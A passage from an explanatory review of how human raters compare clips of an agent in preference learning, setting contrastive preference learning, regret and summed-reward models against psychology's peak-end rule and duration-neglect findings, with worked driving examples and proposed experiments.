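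Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to skip the reward function. They use a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied. In this setting, the optimal advantage of an action has a simple link to the probability that the best policy chooses it:

A\*(s, a) = α × log π\*(a | s)

where π\*(a | s) is that probability and α sets how much variety is worth. The learner can therefore replace the unknown advantages with the agent's own action probabilities. A clip scores highly if the agent would have been likely to do the same things.

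Suppose α is 1, later steps count in full and each clip has two actions. The agent currently takes the actions in the preferred clip with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and those in the rejected clip with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.1 and 0.2, so the predicted chance that the rater would choose as they did is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the rejected one. This changes the agent's behaviour directly, with no reward model and no trial and error. The added constant is also no longer a problem, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

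If raters judge by regret, this method finds the best policy given unlimited comparisons. With one comparison for every two clips, it did better on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks than methods that learn a reward first. When learning from images, it trained 1.6 times as fast as the main baseline, with less than a quarter of the parameters. But a program had labelled the clips by estimated regret, so the labels fit the method's assumption by design.

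With 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset, the method's results were mixed. It scored 109 on one simulated walking task, where the next best method scored 89, but 48 on another, where the best scored 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the only rater for the second dataset followed rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret.

Direct Preference Optimization, a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, is a special case of contrastive preference learning in which each clip has one step and both clips start from the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the general method to learn safe behaviour from stored data. When contrastive preference learning is used on its own, whatever the agent has learned about keeping clear of the van is contained in its action probabilities, so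 a designer has no separate penalty for danger to inspect or limit.

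## The view that raters go by the worst moment and the ending

Under the peak-end rule, raters judge a clip by only two steps, the most intense one and the last one, whereas adding up its rewards or judging how much reward its decisions gave up involves every step. Psychologists have also found that the length of an episode has little effect on its rating, which they call duration neglect.

A rater who judged agents by the worst moment and the ending would penalize half a second close to a parked van as much in a ten-minute run as in a five-second clip. But the rater would score five close passes about the same as one, and would penalize a close pass more if the clip ended on it.

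In the founding experiments of the 1990s and early 2000s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues asked people about films, cold water and medical procedures, but did not ask them to judge an agent.

### Films and cold water

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students six pleasant and six unpleasant films. The films had no plot, so the researchers could lengthen them without changing what happened. One showed penguins diving off a glacier, and another was a medical film of an amputation. Each film had a short version of 21 to 41 seconds and a long version about three times that length. Every student saw half the films in the short version and half in the long one. While watching, they moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and after each film they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort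 on a 100-millimetre line.

Tripling the length of the pleasant films raised the average rating only from 50 to 53, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the six films scored lower in the long version. For one of these, which showed a puppy playing with a flower, viewers had lost interest by the end of the long version and rated it 30 overall, compared with 34 for the short one. Yet the slider had stayed on the positive side for almost the whole film, so viewers who added up their moments of pleasure should have rated the long version higher.

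Average discomfort did rise with length for the unpleasant films, from 55 to 65. But viewers also felt worse as these films went on, so the long versions had worse peaks and endings. To separate the effect of length from the effects of the peak and the ending, Fredrickson and Kahneman calculated correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one quantity falls as the other rises). Overall discomfort had a correlation of 0.76 with the peak, 0.66 with the ending and 0.25 with length. After they allowed for the peak and the ending, the correlation with length was −0.02 for the unpleasant films and 0.06 for the pleasant ones.

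Fredrickson and Kahneman advise caution about these last figures because each student's correlations came from only six films of each kind. For the unpleasant films, the ending also added almost nothing. The peak alone predicted the ratings better than the peak and ending combined, whose correlation with the ratings was 0.69.

In a second experiment, 96 other students ranked the films at the end of the session without having used a slider. Half of them knew beforehand that they would rank the films. For the unpleasant films, the correlation between rank and length was 0.24 among those who knew and 0.12 among the others, who ranked the films from memory. People may therefore neglect length even more after a delay, although the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

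In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) found that people made a choice that adding up their discomfort could not explain. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat.

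Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the long trial's extra half-minute. If the reading at 60 seconds was the peak, the peak-end rule gives the short trial a score of 8.4 and the long trial a score of 7.0, so the long trial should seem less bad.

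The rule also predicts that people will have no preference when both trials have about the same peak and ending. This was the case for 11 students, whose discomfort barely changed as the water warmed. Five of them chose the long trial and six the short one. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial.

Reporting discomfort second by second might have drawn attention to particular moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without the meter. This time, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. In the original experiment, students could usually tell which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice. One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues agree that choosing the long trial was a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have kept their hand in the water if offered a dry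 towel after 60 seconds.

### Painful medical procedures

In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in hospital patients. According to the neuroscientist Shadmehr (2013), 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up hardened masses in the body, reported their pain every minute. An hour after the procedure, they judged its total pain.

The colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 67 minutes, but their length did not predict how much pain patients remembered. Remembered pain correlated at about 0.6 with peak pain, 0.4 with pain in the last few minutes and 0.67 with the two combined. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so peak pain alone accounts for about 36% of the differences in remembered pain. The peak and the ending together account for about 45%, which is a lot for two moments but leaves more than half of the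 differences unexplained.

The pattern held for both procedures, although colonoscopy hurt more at the start and lithotripsy hurt more at the end. When some patients judged their procedure again six months or a year later, the combined correlation was still 0.65.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether a milder ending causes a milder memory, which these correlations can't establish. The researchers randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Staff opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only in the final stage, so it couldn't affect how they handled the earlier stages, and patients never learned which group they were in.

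| Average on a scale from 0 to 10 | Ordinary | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Overall discomfort, rated afterwards | 4.9 | 4.4 |

With equal weights on the peak and the ending, the rule gives 5.3 for the ordinary procedure and 4.85 for the extended one. Both figures are a little high, but the predicted drop of 0.45 is close to the actual drop of 0.5. Some of this agreement may be luck, because patients rated pain and overall discomfort on different scales. Patients in the extended group were also less likely to rank colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences (8%, compared with 14%).

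The effect on whether patients returned was less clear. Over about five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the ordinary group came back for another colonoscopy, a difference that could be due to chance. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history, the reasons for the procedure and the doctors' findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, but the plausible range was from 2% to 96% higher.

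Another result from the trial fits the rule less well. Across all patients, the later rating had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes, and only 0.10 with duration. The trial therefore supports duration neglect, and the effect of a milder ending, more strongly than the idea that patients judge by only two moments.

### Why a few moments can stand for the whole

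Fredrickson and Kahneman explain duration neglect by suggesting that memory works more like a handful of snapshots than a film. People would form an overall impression of an episode by combining a few snapshots, which would not show how long each moment had lasted. If they could instead replay the episode like a film, a long stretch would take up more of the replay than a short one.

Kahneman, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* (2003), gives a reason why people might judge an experience by its worst moment and its ending even when they could work out a total. Someone who looks at a picture of many lines sees at once roughly how long a typical line is, but working out their total length takes effort. People often replace a hard question with an easier one, and they seldom check the result. A patient asked about the total pain of a procedure may therefore report how bad a representative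 moment was.

A representative moment doesn't get worse when there are more moments like it. In general, a rating can be written as

rating = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_Lx_L

where x is how good or bad each moment felt and a is the weight it gets. In a sum, every weight is 1. If each moment has the same value x, the rating is L × x and grows with the length of the episode. In an average, the weights add up to 1, so the rating is x whatever the length. The peak-end rule is an average in which two moments share all the weight and the others get none.

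Fredrickson and Kahneman illustrate the difference between adding and averaging pain with a course of painful daily injections. Someone who adds thinks nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the last two, while someone who averages thinks both courses are equally bad if every injection hurts the same.

Averaging can make an episode seem better even when it contains more pain. Suppose one person reports discomfort of 2, 5 and 8 at five-minute intervals, and another reports 2, 5, 8 and 4. The second episode is worse by the sum of the reports (19 versus 15) but better by the average of the peak and the ending (6 versus 8). In a 1992 study by Varey and Kahneman, people who read such reports judged the second episode to be less unpleasant. The peak and the ending accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and length for another 3%. But these people saw every moment as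 a number, and they were judging someone else's discomfort. The average of all the reports also falls, from 5 to 4.75, so this example rules out adding but doesn't show that people used only the peak and the ending.

Strong emotion attracts attention, which would explain why people pick out the most intense moment. The weight they give the ending is harder to explain. An earlier experiment by Fredrickson suggests that recency alone doesn't account for it. People talked with a new acquaintance for three half-hour sessions and then gave their impression of the relationship. Those who believed it was over judged it largely by how they had felt in the last conversation. That conversation had no such influence on those who expected to meet again, although it was just as recent.

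This matters for agents because researchers usually cut clips out of longer runs. A rater who knows that the car drives on after the clip stops may not treat the last frame as an ending, while one who sees a complete run, with the car parked at its destination, is closer to the people who thought the relationship was over.

People usually know how long an episode lasted but don't think of it when they judge the episode, so Fredrickson and Kahneman suppose that drawing attention to time might overcome the neglect. Kahneman and colleagues think length will matter when an episode is far longer or shorter than people expected, and Ariely (1998) found that it matters when the intensity of pain changes over time.

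### The rule as a preference model

To apply the rule to clips, let r be the rater's reaction to a single step. The score of a clip is then

S(clip) = w × r(most intense step) + (1 − w) × r(last step)

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the peak counts. The scores of two clips then go into the same logistic formula as before.

In the driving example, each step of fast driving is worth 0.4, each step of slow driving 0.35, and the step beside the van −1.1. If w is 0.5 and the close pass comes in the middle of the fast clip, the fast clip scores (−1.1 + 0.4) / 2 = −0.35 and the slow clip scores 0.35. The table shows how often each kind of rater should prefer the slow clip as the fast clip changes. Both clips are always the same length.

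| Fast clip | Prefers slow driving, if raters add up | Prefers slow driving, if raters use peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds, one close pass in the middle | 73% | 67% |
| Five seconds, one close pass at the end | 73% | 81% |
| Five seconds, five close passes, none at the end | 99.9% | 67% |
| Ten minutes, one close pass in the middle | almost 0% | 67% |

The two rules nearly agree on the original five-second clip. In the ten-minute run, the small advantage of fast driving adds up over 1,200 steps and outweighs the close pass, so raters who add up the steps should almost always prefer the fast car. Raters who follow the peak-end rule should judge the long run the same way they judged the clip. They are more sensitive than the first group to a rare danger in a long run, but less sensitive to how often the danger occurs.

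The rule also gives a simple account of the clip that ends before a speeding car hits a brick wall. The regret model requires raters to have some sense of what the car could still achieve, while the peak-end rule only requires them to become more alarmed as the wall gets closer. The last moment is then also the most intense, so the clip gets a very low rating. This explanation requires r to include alarm about harm that hasn't happened, so r is no longer a reward in the usual sense.

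The peak-end rule creates difficulties for a learning agent because the agent maximises a sum of step rewards, and the peak-end score is not a sum. How much a close pass lowers the score depends on whether the same run contains something worse, and a reward computed from one step at a time can't capture this.

Comparisons also reveal less about the general level of the rewards. If the peak always means the worst moment, adding a constant to every step's reward raises every clip's score by that constant, whatever the clip's length, so comparing clips can't reveal it. If raters summed the rewards instead, comparing a short clip with a long one could reveal the constant.

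If raters go by the worst moment and the ending, the blame for a bad rating is limited to two steps, the worst and the last. The worst could be any step in the clip, and a single comparison doesn't show which, so the rule doesn't solve credit assignment.

### Clips with a good peak and a bad one

"Most intense" has an obvious meaning when an experience is painful throughout. The pain scales ran from no pain to extreme pain, so the peak was the highest reading. Each film in the main analysis was either pleasant or unpleasant. Fredrickson and Kahneman also showed viewers two films that produced varied or mixed feelings, but they didn't report the results for those two.

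Clips of agents often contain both good and bad moments. Suppose the fast car also overtakes a lorry skilfully, which is worth 1.0 to the rater, before its close pass, worth −1.1. The last step is again worth 0.4. If the most intense moment is the one furthest from zero, it is the close pass, and the clip scores −0.35. If the overtaking were worth 1.2 instead, it would become the most intense moment, the close pass would no longer count, and the score would jump to 0.8. The predicted share of raters who prefer the slow clip would fall from 67% to 39%.

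This version also depends on where zero is. Adding 0.1 to every step of the original clip turns 1.0 and −1.1 into 1.1 and −1.0, so the overtaking becomes the peak even though the differences between the steps don't change.

A designer can avoid the jump by always using the worst moment. The clip then scores −0.35 however good the overtaking was, so skill can't make up for danger. The designer can instead count both peaks, which lets a good moment offset a bad one. If the best, worst and last steps are weighted equally, the score rises only from 0.10 to 0.17 when the overtaking improves from 1.0 to 1.2.

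Rating a trajectory by its worst moment seems the most natural choice for safety, and it fits the finding that the peak dominated ratings of unpleasant films. But the original experiments don't show how people rate a clip that is both impressive and alarming.

### Why one survey looped its videos

The peak-end rule entered preference learning partly as a warning from Bewley and Lecue, whose system adds up the rewards in a trajectory. In an appendix, they warn that raters may not give every step equal weight. They point out that a video takes time to watch, so it is an experience that raters look back on. The peak-end rule suggests that raters will give extra weight to the later parts, which they remember better, and to the parts that seem especially good or bad. A static picture such as a line plot should cause less of this problem because it isn't viewed over time in the same way.

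Bewley and Lecue took precautions against the peak-end effect in a survey of 62 people, who rated ten pairs of videos for each of four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and driving a small car to a goal. The two videos in a pair played side by side, so neither came first. They also looped with no time limit, so people could watch every part as often as they liked. Bewley and Lecue expected these precautions to reduce the effect only partly, and didn't test whether they worked.

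Looping a clip probably weakens the influence of the ending more than that of the worst moment. After a few repeats, the last frame is no fresher in memory than any other, because the first frame follows it. The close pass is still the most striking moment, and a rater who watches it five times may take it more seriously than one who sees it once.

The survey's results don't settle whether raters go by the worst moment and the ending. Agents trained on these ratings did well on two of the tasks and failed on the other two. In a maze, for example, most runs that reached the top third of the map went on to the goal, so the system rewarded the agent for being anywhere in that area. Bewley and Lecue blame the choice of runs and the even spreading of credit, which would cause this error even if raters weighted every moment equally.

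They also suspected that raters might respond to things that nearly happened, which a sum over the actual steps leaves out. They kept the sum because it was simple and mathematically convenient, but called for a model closer to how people judge. Some later methods no longer assume equal weights. Preference Transformer, for example, learns from the comparisons how much weight to give each moment.

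## Which rule fits people comparing clips of an agent

The people in the film, cold-water and colonoscopy studies judged their own experiences. Two other studies had people compare clips of an agent, then checked which rule their choices followed. Largely the same researchers ran both. Both studies tested regret against the sum of rewards, but neither tested the peak-end rule.

### The delivery game

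Knox and colleagues' delivery game has no randomness and takes place on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. On every other move, it loses 1 on ordinary road or 2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds 1 and a roadblock takes away 1. Coins stay where they are, so the van can drive over the same one repeatedly, but a coin at best cancels the loss from the road.

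The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They described the rewards as dollars and explained that the van should make as much money as possible. Each person drove the van on practice maps that taught one or two things at a time, then twice on the real map. After that, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

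Each clip lasted three moves, and Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree. Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination on ordinary road. In one clip it drives three cells closer, for a total reward of −3. In the other it drives back and forth over two coins, for a total reward of 0, and ends one cell farther away. A rater who adds up the rewards should pick the coins 95% of the time. The state value starts at 41 and ends at 44 after the direct drive or 40 after the coins. The direct drive therefore has a regret of 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0 and the coins have a regret of 41 − (0 + 40) = 1, so a rater who judges by regret should pick the direct drive 73% of the time.

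After excluding people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured each rule by its cross-entropy loss on answers they had not used for fitting. They knew the true rewards, so they only had to fit one number for each rule, which set how consistently raters followed it.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.620 |
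| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 |

These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54%, 56% and 58% for the rater's answer. Regret fits better than the sum, but neither predicts individual choices well. The losses make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because a "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.693 even when the model correctly predicts an even split. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not improve any of the results.

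The weighted mix shows where the two rules fall short. It scores a clip as

score = a × V\*(first state) + b × partial return + c × V\*(last state)

The sum of rewards corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The best fit, scaled so that the largest weight is 1, was −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Raters therefore counted the van's prospects at the end almost as much as the rewards in the clip. They also judged a clip less favorably when the van started in a good position, but this effect was only about half as strong as it would be under regret.

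The bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy does not depend on the first state, so its weights would be 0, 1 and 1 if raters estimated future rewards correctly. The fitted weight on the first state is about halfway between the weights given by this rule and by regret. When Knox and colleagues used a rule of this form to learn rewards from the human data, regret did as well or better.

State values also mattered independently of the sum. Among pairs whose sums differed by exactly 1, and among those whose sums differed by exactly 2, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's state value improved more. The correlations were at least 0.3, and chance would produce such a result less than once in 10,000 tries.

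A better description of raters is useful mainly if it produces a better agent. Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into equal portions and learned a reward function from each. With about 18 to 91 comparisons per portion, the regret model produced a van that drove nearly as well as possible more often than the sum model did, although the difference at 18 could be chance. With about 180 or more, both models always did. When they tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps, those from the sum model failed about twice as often as those from the regret model at some sample sizes, but the two performed similarly at others.

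These results include extra comparisons that the researchers collected only to help the sum, some of which show clips that end early. Without those clips, the sum failed badly, while regret still scored 0.999 out of 1.

### Attempts to change how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could influence people to follow one rule or the other. They used versions of the delivery game and compared each group with a control group they did not try to influence. The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target rule ranks higher.

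| What the researchers changed | Target rule | People in target and control groups | Agreement in control group | Agreement in target group | Significant shift towards the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the rule's numbers | Sum | 39 and 42 | 49% | 75% | Yes |
| Displayed the rule's numbers | Regret | 43 and 42 | 56% | 76% | Yes |
| Trained raters | Sum | 10 and 10 | 54% | 76% | Yes |
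| Trained raters | Regret | 10 and 10 | 69% | 75% | Yes |
| Trained raters, then switched games | Sum | 10 and 10 | 60% | 86% | Yes |
| Trained raters, then switched games | Regret | 10 and 10 | 73% | 73% | No |
| Changed the question | Sum | 9 and 9 | 55% | 65% | Yes |
| Changed the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 70% | 69% | No |
| Changed the question in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 68% | 69% | No |
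| Changed the question in a game with chance | Regret | 10 and 10 | 66% | 61% | No |

In the display experiment, one group saw each clip's score while comparing, and another saw its regret, shown as "opportunity cost". Both groups used these numbers without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the method as a proof of concept, because a designer who can show these numbers already knows the true rewards and has no need to learn them from raters.

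For the training experiment, the researchers taught each rater to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice pairs with feedback, and warned them against the other rule. The raters also reported how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those taught regret averaged 6.3 and those taught the sum averaged 4.2. People could follow the sum when told to, but they often disagreed with the choice it gave.

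The second game had different rewards and involved a spaceship flying towards Earth through asteroids and space junk. Raters who had learned to add up rewards in the delivery game kept doing so, but training in regret did not carry over. The raters trained in regret found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to do the calculation, although they again agreed with their rule more than the other group did (6.6 against 4.8).

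Changing the question takes much less effort than training raters. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" When the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", agreement with the sum rose by ten percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not increase agreement with regret. The researchers chose the wordings by voting among themselves, so other wordings might work better.

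The game with chance added tunnels that carried the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one was a good bet far from the destination and a bad one close to it. In this game, regret can disagree with the change in expected return, because the change in expected return also counts luck. Neither of the questions written for these two rules, quoted earlier, moved people's choices significantly towards the rule it was written for. The question meant to direct attention to outcomes instead moved them significantly towards regret. In the control group, the two rules agreed with people's choices about equally often (68% and 66%). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people forgive a reckless move that happens to end well, which a designer would need to know about near misses.

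Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learned reward functions from each group's answers. Pushing people towards the rule the learner assumed usually produced better agents. Training people to add up rewards did not, probably because the data contained too few clips that ended early. Training in regret helped in the spaceship game, even though it had not changed how well people's choices fitted the rule. This result is hard to explain. The researchers judged all these results by comparing curves, without a formal test.

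The significance tests for people's choices also warrant some caution because they treat each answer as independent, even though each person in the smaller groups gave about 50. Answers from ten people with similar habits can look like hundreds of independent observations. The groups may also have differed in who remained after exclusions. In the training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the group taught the sum, but only 1 of 11 from the group taught regret.

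### What untrained raters were doing

In every control group in the games without chance, people's choices agreed with regret more often than with the sum. The gap was 7 percentage points in the display experiment and 13 to 15 points in the others. Pushing people towards regret may have had a weak effect largely because their choices were already close to it.

"Untrained" here means that nobody had taught these people a rule for comparing clips. They had still learned all the rewards and practised driving the van. In the display experiment, even the control group had seen the "opportunity cost" of their own driving during practice. The later control groups had the same training as people in the display experiment, according to the paper's main text, but its appendix contradicts this and says they saw only the "score so far", which is the sum. If the appendix is right, their preference for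 regret is more striking, because their training had drawn their attention to the sum.

This also doesn't show that the raters calculated regret. On ordinary road, moving one cell closer to the destination raises the state value by 1, so a rater who only asks whether the van is getting closer will often choose the same clip as one who works out the best possible route.

Ties may account for part of the gap. Most moves in the delivery game carry the same penalty, so many pairs of clips have equal sums, which can't predict which clip a person will choose. Regret still mispredicted about three in ten choices by untrained raters. Training the raters reduced this to about one in four.

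How closely people fit a rule also depends on the measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that, by cross-entropy loss, untrained raters in the spaceship game fitted regret better than trained raters fitted the sum. By simple agreement, the trained raters fitted their rule better, agreeing with the sum 86% of the time, while untrained raters agreed with regret 73% of the time.

A method that assumes raters compare the total reward in each clip needs raters who have learned to ignore where the agent is heading, and many of them will think this is wrong. Assuming regret takes the designer less effort because people already seem to judge that way, at least in a game whose rewards they know.

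### How far the evidence reaches

People who rate real agents are rarely told how bad each outcome is. In the delivery game, everyone knew that the penalty for hitting a sheep was 50 times the penalty for an ordinary move, so they had little room to disagree about how bad an accident was. Of the 85 people who passed Knox and colleagues' comprehension test, 35 preferred a collision with a sheep at least once. The researchers took such a choice as a sign of confusion or inattention and discarded all of those people's answers. That is reasonable, but it means the data can't show how often ordinary raters overlook an obvious danger.

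Hitting a sheep also ends the run, so the worst moment in the game always comes last, and raters never see the van drive on afterwards. A collision is bad under all three rules. The game has no near misses, because the van always goes where it steers and can pass right beside a sheep without penalty or risk.

A three-move clip is a poor test of rules about memory, such as the rule that people forget how long something lasted. The worst move and the last move make up two-thirds of the clip, unless they are the same move. For comparison, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which people rated clips of simulated robots. Clips of a hopping robot could run up to 200 steps because 50 were too few to judge its behaviour. However, a step in that simulation is much smaller than a move on a grid, where each move is a complete decision. Knox and colleagues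 varied clip length from 1 to 20 moves, but only with simulated raters.

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell, Booth and Stone worked on both studies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), by an overlapping team, repeats the finding that regret describes people better and builds on it. Knox also helped develop contrastive preference learning. There is no known independent replication of the delivery-game result, and no known study fits the peak-end rule to people's comparisons of clips.

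The nearest thing to such a study is *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), which used 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could stop and redirect it. One model assumed that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse until the person stepped in. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumed that the behaviour looked better up to a peak and then worse. The steady-decline model predicted the time left until a correction with an average error of about 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the peak model. It also inferred more accurately where the person wanted the object to go.

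This result is weak evidence for or against the peak-end rule for clips. The peak in Wang's model is the robot's best moment, whereas a rater worried about danger would look for the worst. Deciding when to interrupt a robot also differs from judging a finished clip. But the order of events did matter. When Wang shuffled the model's moment-by-moment values, its predictions of when people would step in got worse.

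### A promising position or a good ending

The weight of 0.94 on the last state may show that raters think about what the van can still earn, but an end effect, in which raters give extra weight to whatever they saw last, could produce much the same number. For example, a van that stops one cell from its destination has a high state value and also leaves the viewer with a pleasing last picture, so raters would prefer that clip under either explanation.

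The fitted weight of −0.53 on the first state suggests that raters used more than the ending. Under the regret rule, a good start counts against the van because it should have achieved more from there, while an end effect gives no reason to penalise a good start. But someone who likes to see things improve would also favour a clip with a poor start and a good finish, so the weight is only weak evidence for regret.

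After the display experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed pairs in which both clips began in the same state. The value of that state cancels out, so regret makes the same predictions as the bootstrapped return in the games without chance. These experiments give strong reasons to doubt that people only add up rewards, but they can't show whether people judge regret, look ahead from the last frame, or respond to the last frame itself.

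The difference matters when danger has passed before the clip ends. A rater who looks ahead from the last frame sees nothing wrong, while one who remembers the worst moment still sees a problem.

Researchers could separate an end effect from the value of the last state by changing only the order of events. Suppose two vans take routes of equal length between the same two cells, and each route has one pothole with a reward of −6 and four ordinary moves with a reward of −1 each. One van hits the pothole in the middle and the other on its last move. Raters who go by the sum, regret or the bootstrapped return should have no preference, because the clips have the same total reward and the same first and last states. A rater who reacts to the rewards and weights the worst and last moves equally would score the clip −3.5 with the pothole in the middle and −6 with it at the end, and should prefer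 the clip with the pothole in the middle 92% of the time.

### Clips that would separate the rules

A rater's reactions could follow the van's prospects instead of the costs, and the peak-end rule would then make different predictions. A useful experiment would have to distinguish these two versions of the rule from each other and the rule from its rivals. Three kinds of clip pairs, with five moves in each clip, would do this.

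- **Pothole or gravel.** Both vans travel between the same two cells. One pays 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1, for a total of 10. The other takes a gravel track and pays 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 13.
- **Direct or dithering.** Both vans start in the same cell and pay 1 per move. One drives straight towards the destination, while the other wanders and ends four cells further from it.
- **Far start or near start.** Both vans pay 1 per move and end in the same cell. One drives there directly from five cells away. The other starts one cell away, drives two cells in the wrong direction and comes back.

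| Rater's rule | Pothole or gravel | Direct or dithering | Far start or near start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Pothole | No preference | No preference |
| Regret | Pothole | Direct | Far start |
| Bootstrapped return | Pothole | Direct | No preference |
| Peak-end, reacting to costs | Gravel | No preference | No preference |
| Peak-end, reacting to prospects | Pothole, narrowly | Direct | Near start |

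Each rule produces a different row, so the three kinds of pairs together would identify which rule a rater uses. The far-start pair is especially informative. Both clips have the same rewards and ending, but the van that started far away made no mistakes, so a rater who judges by regret prefers its clip. A rater who reacts to prospects and remembers the worst moment prefers the other clip, because that van was never as far from its destination.

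Some of this work could begin without new raters, because Knox and colleagues published their data, which include pairs with different starts and the same ending. Researchers could also add the rewards of the worst and last moves to the weighted mix and see whether the loss falls below 0.548. But those clips are too short for a convincing test of the peak-end rule. New experiments would need longer clips in which the worst moment comes well before the end and the van carries on afterwards.

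Researchers would also need to know how raters react to each moment, which the costs alone don't show. A separate group could move a slider while watching the clips, as students did with films in Fredrickson and Kahneman's study. The researchers could then calculate the peak and the ending from those reactions before asking anyone else to choose between the clips.

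## Whether peaks and endings predict ratings better than an average

No known study has tested the peak-end rule on clips of agents, so the best evidence comes from people rating their own past feelings. The original experiments showed that these people don't simply add up how they felt at each moment, but they might still average over every moment.

An average and a peak-end rule treat brief danger very differently. In the driving example, a step of fast driving is worth 0.4, a step of slow driving 0.35 and a close pass by the van −1.1. The table shows the scores for three versions of the fast clip, each ending on ordinary fast driving. The slow clip scores 0.35 under either rule.

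| Fast clip | Average of all steps | Peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds, one close pass | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Five seconds, five close passes | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Ten minutes, one close pass | 0.399 | −0.35 |

Raters who average over all the steps would favour the slow car in the five-second clips but the fast car in the ten-minute run, where one bad step in 1,200 hardly changes the average. Raters who follow the peak-end rule would favour the slow car in both.

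Averaging and adding rank clips of equal length in the same order, because the sum is the average multiplied by the number of steps. So if people average, the usual assumption in preference learning, that they add, still ranks equal-length clips correctly, and psychologists' evidence against adding is only a small problem for it.

### What the pooled evidence shows

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The peak and the ending had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later ratings, with a plausible range of 0.49 to 0.66. The two moments therefore account for about a third of the variance in ratings (24% to 44%). The result held across all the conditions examined.

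Other features of an experience predicted ratings less well, including its beginning, its trend (whether it got better or worse), how much it varied, and its trough (its least intense moment). Duration had essentially no effect.

However, the overall average predicted ratings about as well as the peak and the ending did. In the large colonoscopy trial, it predicted them better than either the peak or the ending alone. There is strong pooled evidence that people don't add up the moments of an experience, but it doesn't show that they judge by the peak and the ending instead of by every moment.

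### Why the two rules are hard to tell apart

The average includes the peak and the ending. Both also tend to rise and fall with the rest of an experience, because someone sensitive to pain reports more of it at every moment and a feeling usually lasts from one moment to the next.

Suppose four patients report their pain four times during a procedure.

| Patient | Reports | Average | Peak and end |
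|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 5, 7, 8, 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| D | 1, 1, 9, 1 | 3 | 5 |

For A, B and C, the peak-end score is the average plus 0.5. Whatever overall ratings these three give, those ratings will correlate equally with both scores, so no number of patients like them could show which rule people use. Only D helps, because D had an easier time than B according to the average but a worse one according to the peak-end rule. D's pain was mild except for one short spike, the same pattern as a clip with a brief moment of danger.

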